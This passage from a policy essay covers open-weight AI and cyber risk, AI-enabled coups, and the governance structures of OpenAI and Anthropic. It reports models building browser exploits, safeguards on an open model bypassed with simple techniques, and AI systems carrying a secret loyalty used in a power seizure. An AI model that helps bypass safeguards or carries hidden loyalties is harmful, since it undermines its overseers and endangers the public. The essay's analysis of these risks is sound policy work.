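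In the joint test of Kimi K3, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal would normally face those safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, refused none of AISI's tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. An open model that is months behind in ability may already be the most useful one available to someone without special access.

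*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment, which used the Firefox browser. When a company publishes a fix for a software flaw, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't received the update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built web pages that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking at most 48 hours and costing about $1,000 for each.

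The researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparations, including a realistic copy of the environment. The latest attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. But the successful attacks are the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024. A closed model with good safeguards might have refused, but nothing stopped GLM-5.3, even when the researchers used it through hosting companies, including Z.ai.

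It is harder to tell whether such abilities have led to much more harm. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, reasoning that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change. A wave of serious software flaws, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. With Firefox, for example, the attacker also has to get people to visit the harmful page.

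A sudden rise in reported flaws fits both sides' predictions. Defenders would report many more flaws whether they were using AI successfully or struggling to keep up with attackers. It is also unclear from the reports whether people found the flaws with open or closed models. Better evidence would be a count of damaging attacks that investigators had traced to a particular model.

### When equal access favours defence

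Zuckerberg's argument for giving defenders the same tools as attackers is strongest for software in the long term. If a defender uses a model to find and fix every flaw it can detect, an attacker with the same model will find none left to exploit.

In the short term, better models can help attackers more than defenders. The Firefox experiment shows how a repair can itself create danger. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of known flaws that many users haven't yet repaired, examined 18 Firefox repairs and found a median wait of 19 days before users could get them. Repairs to business software typically take many weeks or months. An attacker who needs two days to prepare an attack therefore has more than two weeks to use it against Firefox users, and much longer against many businesses. Mozilla has since moved to weekly updates, which helps but can still leave time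 for an attack. Developers could also keep repairs secret until they are ready to deliver them.

Biology favours the attacker much more than software does. Suppose a new infection doubles every week and a vaccine takes 20 weeks. If nothing else slows the infection, one case becomes about a million before anyone receives a dose. If AI halved the time to ten weeks, there would be only about 1,000 cases. But AI can't deliver a vaccine the way a company updates a browser. Someone still has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while the infection spreads by itself.

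Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how many defenders need the model. Almost every organisation has software to protect, and volunteers maintain many of the programs that others depend on, so a list of approved users will leave out many people with a good reason to be on it. Far fewer people design vaccines or screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and most of them work for institutions that a developer can identify. Restricting a model's most advanced biological abilities to approved users would therefore lose much less defensive benefit than restricting its ability to repair software in the same way.

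Open weights in particular sometimes help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can also stop millions of others. A critic in the same article thought the benefit was overstated. If a hosted model would do the same work, open weights give a defender little beyond a lower price.

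### What a head start is worth

The months between a closed model and its open equivalent give defenders time to prepare. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that selected defenders would get Claude Mythos Preview. About three weeks later, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good, completing the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI noted that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, so the launch is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights.

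The weights of GLM-5.3, an open model, appeared nearly five months after the Mythos announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model gave everyone similar cyber abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if its own caution looks necessary. GLM-5.3 may also be less capable than they suggest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which, counting back from its release, would be before Mythos Preview. Either way, defenders had at least several months before an open model offered similar abilities.

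According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. How many people this protected depends on how quickly they got the repairs. Suppose defenders take a month to find and repair a flaw, and attackers get an equally good model after five months. Users then have four months to install the repair. That is plenty for a browser that updates itself. If a hospital's machines are serviced once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, only a third of them will have the repair in time. A head start two months longer would raise the share to half.

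A head start is also most useful against old flaws. Once attackers have an equally capable model, every newly published repair gives them another opportunity to attack, as it did with Firefox. Defenders who use the head start only to repair known flaws will have to keep racing attackers afterwards, while also learning to deliver repairs faster will better prepare them for the next model. They may not have long. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

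### The danger of power in a few hands

Developers that restrict their best models to reduce misuse also become more powerful relative to everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme result, a seizure of power. Anthropic fears that AI will free authoritarian governments from needing many people's cooperation. The same concern applies to coups, because soldiers and officials could no longer stop one by refusing to take part.

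Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later uses in its armed forces. A small group could also have sole use of models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. These arguments concern how a coup could succeed, not how likely one is. Nobody has data on such coups, so it's impossible to compare their probability directly with the results of a misuse test.

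Open weights reduce some of these dangers more than others. They prevent a small group from being the only one able to use the released model. They also let outsiders search the model for a secret loyalty, though nobody yet has a reliable way to find one. They offer little protection against a ruler who controls armed robots and the computers that run them. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the supply of computing power and specialised chips.

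Tests can measure how much more the best closed model can do than the best open one, which is one part of the problem. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. A few months' lead can therefore include an ability that nobody using open weights has. The gap is even wider if companies keep stronger models for internal use, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly do.

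A rough calculation suggests that giving an advanced model to several holders, but not to everyone, could reduce both the danger of a power grab and the danger of a mass attack. Suppose a group's attempt to seize power fails if any other holder of an equally good model resists effectively, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The attempt would succeed half the time with one other holder, but only about once in 1,000 times with ten. Now suppose one person in ten million would use the model for a mass attack. Ten holders would be very unlikely to include such a person, but a billion users would include about 100.

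On these assumptions, most of the protection against a monopoly comes from the first few independent holders, while most of the danger of misuse comes from giving the model to everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors similarly recommend sharing powerful abilities among several independent parties. Keeping those parties independent is hard. Five American companies might all have to obey the same order from Washington, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June 2026. Holders in other countries would be a stronger check on the US government, but sharing with them would conflict with the aim of keeping a national lead. With open weights, no government or company has to choose the holders, and none can exclude them later.

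### Staged access, delayed weights and access for researchers

Staged access to Mythos Preview was valuable to defenders, but Anthropic decided who deserved it. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. The criticism is fair, because attackers often look for the least protected target. But a developer could address it by approving many more small teams, without publishing the weights.

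Z.ai tried a different compromise with GLM-5.3. In August it announced that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was enough time to find some flaws but not to protect many people from them, since the median wait for the Firefox repairs was longer than two weeks. The stronger safeguards did not help much either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards.

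A delay of six months or more would be much more useful, especially if the developer let defenders use the model throughout. Competition makes this difficult. If Z.ai held its weights back for six months but Moonshot released a similar model after two, attackers would wait only two months, and Z.ai would have lost customers for little benefit. Z.ai could then argue, correctly, that its release would add little risk. A long delay would therefore probably need a common rule, and the rule would have to cover Chinese developers, who release most of the strongest open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

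Researchers are the easiest group to serve without a general release, though the substitute is imperfect. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's safeguards can block legitimate research, such as a simulation of online behavior that has to include abusive language. Companies also retire models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat. A developer could deal with both problems by giving approved researchers access to a version without safeguards and to old models. For research on a model's internal workings, it could release the weights of a less dangerous model. Part of AISI's safety research relies on open weights. Someone other than the developer would have to approve the researchers, so that the developer doesn't choose its own critics.

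None of these measures separates a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. A hosted service can do so by helping hospital engineers with software flaws while refusing questions about making a virus more infectious. With open weights, the best available method is filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. An open model with little knowledge of biological weapons could still help people repair software, but attackers could use the same skills, and someone might supply the missing knowledge of biology.

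## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

A developer that delays a model or limits access to it usually gives up money, and its owners may object. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this problem by setting it up as a nonprofit, which has no owners. OpenAI has become the longest-running test so far of whether a nonprofit can put caution ahead of competition.

### A laboratory without shareholders

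The founders' emails show that they feared both Google's lead and any one party's control of advanced AI. When Altman suggested in May 2015 that they develop it before Google, he also proposed that the technology belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and that the people who built it earn start-up-style pay if they succeeded. A month later he suggested that five people, including Musk and himself, decide how to use the technology whenever the answer wasn't obvious.

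When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By launching as a nonprofit, it in effect gave up a financial reward for speed. Its donors could stop giving, but they had no shares that would lose value if it delayed a product.

OpenAI still wanted to develop advanced AI first. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to offer researchers more money, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Armstrong's model, this kind of enmity makes teams less careful even if no money is at stake.

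Money soon became a problem for OpenAI. Musk, Altman and other backers had pledged $1 billion, but only $133 million had arrived by 2021, according to tax filings. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total costs that year were $442 million.

By then the founders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company but disagreed over who would run it. In September 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", the kind of outcome they had started OpenAI to prevent. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February. That December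 he emailed them that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without "billions per year immediately".

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity and that it feared late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for proper precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

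Armstrong's model shows how valuable such a promise could be. Suppose again that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. If the trailing team keeps racing, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and the trailing team's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the trailing team drops out, the leader can be completely safe and the trailing team's payoff doubles to 0.6.

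In the model, though, the trailing team knows that it will lose. A real company seldom knows that, so by stopping it would give up a chance of winning. OpenAI also left itself to decide which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are. The promise is also hard to apply when rivals are nearly tied. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and its own chance is 55%. The rival has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that nobody knows who will be first. If the rival had made the same promise, each company might be obliged to help the other.

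In the same document, OpenAI explained why it would race until then. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because arguing for safety would not be enough on its own. Staying at the cutting edge required more money than its donors had supplied.

### Profits with a limit

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but their returns were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

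An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it would have earned $500 million, the cap would make no difference.

A cap on returns can make investors more cautious. Suppose a careful plan has a 50% chance of returning 100 times the investment, and a reckless plan has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns an average of 100 times the investment and the careful plan 50. A cap of 100 times lowers the reckless plan's average to 10 and leaves the careful plan's at 50, so the investor should prefer the careful plan. But a hundredfold return is enormous, and investors who expect much less still have the usual reasons to hurry. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025.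 At that rate, a cap of 100 times would rise to more than 600 times within ten years.

The nonprofit's board had other protections. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in all, but it received rights only to technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. On paper, the board could therefore deny its largest investor the most powerful and dangerous systems.

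None of these protections applied to the staff. OpenAI gave them stakes so it could compete for researchers with companies that offered shares. By 2023, almost everyone whose work the nonprofit depended on stood to gain from the company's growth.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive. It had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Under OpenAI's rules, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, and the outsiders and Sutskever formed a majority of four. No shareholder could outvote them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

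Within three days of Altman's removal, Microsoft announced that it was hiring him and Brockman to lead a new research team. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed it too. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board led by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce.

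Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and his removal put the sale at risk. Many employees were also loyal to him, or angry that the directors had explained so little. Nobody can tell how many would have signed without the sale, but the directors could not offer a comparable reward to anyone who stayed.

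Microsoft's offer mattered even more. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if closing OpenAI had ended the work, but the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. Using the board's legal power to close OpenAI would therefore probably not have made AI development any more cautious.

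That weekend the directors also approached Anthropic about a possible merger, but Amodei declined. This may be the closest OpenAI has come to joining a safety-minded rival, though the board was trying to survive a crisis rather than carry out the Charter's promise.

The episode is better evidence of the board's power than of its caution. The directors said they removed Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with them, and never said they did it to slow the company down. The interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, denied that they had removed him over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had kept information from the board, including the plan to release ChatGPT, and had misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, the board could not have judged how careful OpenAI was, whatever powers it had. Until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI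 also risked losing their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which made it harder for outsiders to learn what was happening.

The board might have kept Altman out if it had explained its reasons, lined up a respected successor and spoken to Microsoft before firing him. In March 2024, lawyers hired by the new board concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a full report of their findings.

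### Investors ask for ordinary shares

OpenAI's need for money then put the nonprofit's control in question. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion, which they could ask to have back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. That December OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation, remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would receive shares in return and spend its wealth on charitable work. OpenAI said that investors providing such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." In April 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a $40 billion investment that would shrink if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

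These conditions are strong evidence that competition for funding weakened OpenAI's safeguards. Investors could buy shares in rivals with no cap on returns, so OpenAI's special terms made it harder to raise money and buy chips.

Former employees and other critics responded with an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general supervise charities and can stop them from misusing their assets. The signers argued that controlling the company was the nonprofit's best way to pursue its mission, so no number of shares could replace that control. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

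An ordinary company could have restructured once its directors and shareholders agreed. OpenAI's nonprofit status therefore gave its original purpose some protection, but this came more from public officials with legal power over charities than from OpenAI's own board.

### What the Foundation controls

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. New investment has since reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5%, but it can still appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time.

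The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain terms. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests as they otherwise would. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own tests. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director. OpenAI also agreed to stay in California, to reduce risks to teenagers, and to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes in how it is governed.

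These are stronger powers than most safety teams have, and the 2023 board had no separate committee that could halt a release. The main weakness is that, as of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. The Delaware terms gave the Foundation until October 2026 to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, which could still leave a large majority supervising themselves. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, but its safety chief attributed the decision to the company's own standards, so the case doesn't show whether the committee would overrule executives who wanted a release.

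The change also gave the Foundation a different interest in the company's success. To see how the nonprofit's share would change, suppose investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. This figure and the totals below are invented.

| Total that OpenAI eventually earns for its owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
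| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with the new stake unless OpenAI earns more than about $1.35 trillion. The table leaves out the Foundation's rights to more shares. Critics object that the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on an extraordinary success, which is the case the founders designed the cap for. The new stake also gives directors a reason to be less cautious. Under the caps, the nonprofit gained nothing from ordinary commercial growth, but now every 10% rise in the company's value adds about $14 billion to what the Foundation can spend on good causes. A conscientious director might hesitate to delay a model if the delay would cost medical research billions of dollars.

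The nonprofit has also lost its power over Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that it had reached AGI, and in April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the provision that had made such a claim a risk to Microsoft.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million, sued the company and Altman in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. He later moved the case to federal court. He asked the court to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman from the board and award any damages to OpenAI's charity. Twelve former employees filed a brief in April 2025 saying that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

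OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company and had wanted to control it himself, as the 2017 emails suggest. It also countersued him, arguing that he was trying to slow OpenAI down for his own benefit. By then Musk was running a competitor, xAI, and he admitted at the trial that xAI had trained its models partly by distilling OpenAI's.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit had passed. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the claim at $150 billion. Because the verdict rested on the time limit, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The trial also didn't examine whether the new structure had made OpenAI less careful, and the judge excluded the question of human extinction. The attorneys general can still enforce the terms they agreed with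 OpenAI in 2025.

### Could donations have paid for it?

OpenAI defends its changes by arguing that its mission requires huge amounts of computing power, which donations could never buy. The figures support the claim about donations. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day, which is roughly the total it had received in donations by 2021.

OpenAI needs that much computing power only if it has to build AGI itself, or at least stay close to those who might. Its official mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and critics point out that a nonprofit could pursue this more cheaply by testing other companies' models, publishing safety research or advising governments. On this view, OpenAI chose to race to build AGI, then treated the cost as a reason to weaken the safeguards that were supposed to restrain it.

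OpenAI's Charter says that a developer must be at the frontier to influence what happens there, and Amodei makes a similar argument for Anthropic. This is a reasonable argument for raising money from investors, but it doesn't show that every concession to them was necessary. OpenAI raised about $13 billion from Microsoft while its cap on investors' returns was in place. The investors of 2024 and 2025 demanded more, and nobody knows how much they would have provided if OpenAI had refused. After OpenAI reversed course in May 2025 and let the nonprofit keep appointing the directors, it raised money at much higher valuations, which suggests that it had offered more than it needed to.

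Even so, if OpenAI had kept the cap, it might have had fewer chips and fallen behind. Only someone who thinks its rivals are more reckless would count that as a loss for safety. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it was prepared to help a rival win if that rival was at least as careful.

### The share sale, the grants and the promise in late 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially with the US financial regulator in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, but had not decided when to go ahead, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September Altman said that the sale would not happen until 2027. The company had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* linked the filing to the company's need for more cash as competition in AI intensifies.

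A stock market listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's right to choose directors, but it would let employees sell their shares easily and see the price react immediately to every delay. In 2023, a single planned share sale gave staff a reason to oppose the board. After a listing, employees would see how a similar decision affected the value of their shares within minutes. But OpenAI would also have to tell investors and the public much more about its finances and the risks it faces.

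The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. This made the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. It gave away about $41 million during the year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end.

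Its giving has since grown. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, says that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The grants include more than $125 million for scientific data that researchers can share, announced in September in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. But nearly all of those assets are holdings in a company whose shares are not publicly traded, and a new charity that spent many billions in its first year would probably waste some of them.

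Most of these grants, however useful, do not make OpenAI more careful. The exception may be AI resilience, one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes, which supports technical work to reduce the risks of AI. This work could help protect people from every developer's models, but it is no substitute for the Foundation using its power over OpenAI.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it has survived the restructuring, at least formally, because the terms agreed with Delaware require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. The promise has become more relevant since 2018, because Anthropic now tells investors that it expects its future models to speed up AI research dramatically. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, and could argue that this doesn't break the promise, since the two companies are only months apart and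 either might be first. No rival has a clear way to make OpenAI keep the promise. The Foundation's directors are best placed to insist on it, but most of them also help to run the company that would have to stop competing.

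## Whether ownership and control change how careful a developer is

OpenAI's history is a single case, and other developers have divided power differently. Owners or directors can make a developer more careful only if they can overrule or replace its executives and have a reason to do so. Those who would lose money from a late release will be tempted to hurry it instead. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half if every developer gives full weight to the hazard it creates. A perfectly enforced duty to the public could achieve roughly that, but it would achieve less if only one company had such a duty.

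### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also consider people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic added an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses four of the company's seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

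Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one was for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
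| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters | No |

The trust's four seats are a majority of the seven-member board, but one has an extra condition. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the board's nominating committee can object when the trust names this "designated" director or removes them without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on the decision. The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

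Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq usually requires listed companies to have independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and still forced the board to bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees have a vote, and many own shares that could lose value if the company delays a model. Some joined because of its reputation for safety, so they might support a delay anyway. But the trustees are the only people in Anthropic's governance structure who have no financial reason to oppose a delay. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation do have one, because the foundation's charitable spending depends on OpenAI's value. Anthropic has promised 5%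 of its shares to a charitable fund, but that fund is separate from the trust.

The trust lacked a working majority on the board in the weeks before the share sale. One of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's appointees held three of the six remaining seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He could therefore have won a vote against all three appointees if the other directors had backed him.

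### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic said when announcing an earlier appointment that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, called relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

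Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security research group; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Stubbs. The fifth place had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was less independent as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to upset the company. A long waiting period before trustees could work there would remove that incentive.

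None of the four has made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

### What the trust could do about a dangerous model

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and they choose directors who supervise the executives. Before the share sale, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust had appointed both of its members as of October,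 but Stokel-Walker reports that the filing doesn't make clear who has the final say over a dangerous release. OpenAI's terms with California are more explicit, because they let a committee of its Foundation halt such a release.

Trustees who disagreed with the chief executive might therefore have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss him. That process could be fast enough to withdraw a model that customers use on Anthropic's computers, but it would probably be too slow to prevent an accident during training. Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's approval for some decisions that depend on rivals' behaviour, but the company has rewritten that policy before.

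Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's next model. The delay shows that the company's structure allows caution when the chief executive wants it, but it isn't evidence that the trust could impose caution against the chief executive's wishes.

### How the structure can change

Anthropic said in 2023 that very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment. Four days before the October 2026 filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. After the filing, Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

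The founders' power is also designed to last. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce their 50.1%, and if a majority of them can't agree, their votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Once most founders have left and their special stock is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, so an investor would need more than one election to replace them. If someone else obtained the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

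Ordinary shareholders therefore have little power to punish a delay. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would ask shareholders for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spent billions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public-benefit duty. But Anthropic needs revenue from new models to meet its huge computing commitments, whether or not shareholders can vote.

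### Who can sue for the public benefit

Delaware allows only shareholders to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2% of its shares were worth about $19 billion. Since Anthropic went public, $2 million in shares has been enough, which makes it far easier to find someone who can sue.

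Winning such a lawsuit would still be hard. The law treats directors as having met their duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Suppose Anthropic's staff warned of a 5% chance that a model would cause a major cyberattack, and the directors discussed the warning but released the model because they decided the benefits outweighed the risk. A court would probably not interfere. Victims of the attack could not sue for breach of this duty, though they might have other claims.

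The attorneys general could influence OpenAI's restructuring only because a charity controlled the company. A public benefit corporation without a nonprofit in control has no such public official to defend its purpose, so it depends on shareholders to do so, and most of them bought their shares to make money.

The legal form of a public benefit corporation does more to protect directors who choose caution. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that Twitter's directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's directors could likewise reject a profitable release without having to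 show that doing so would eventually make shareholders richer.

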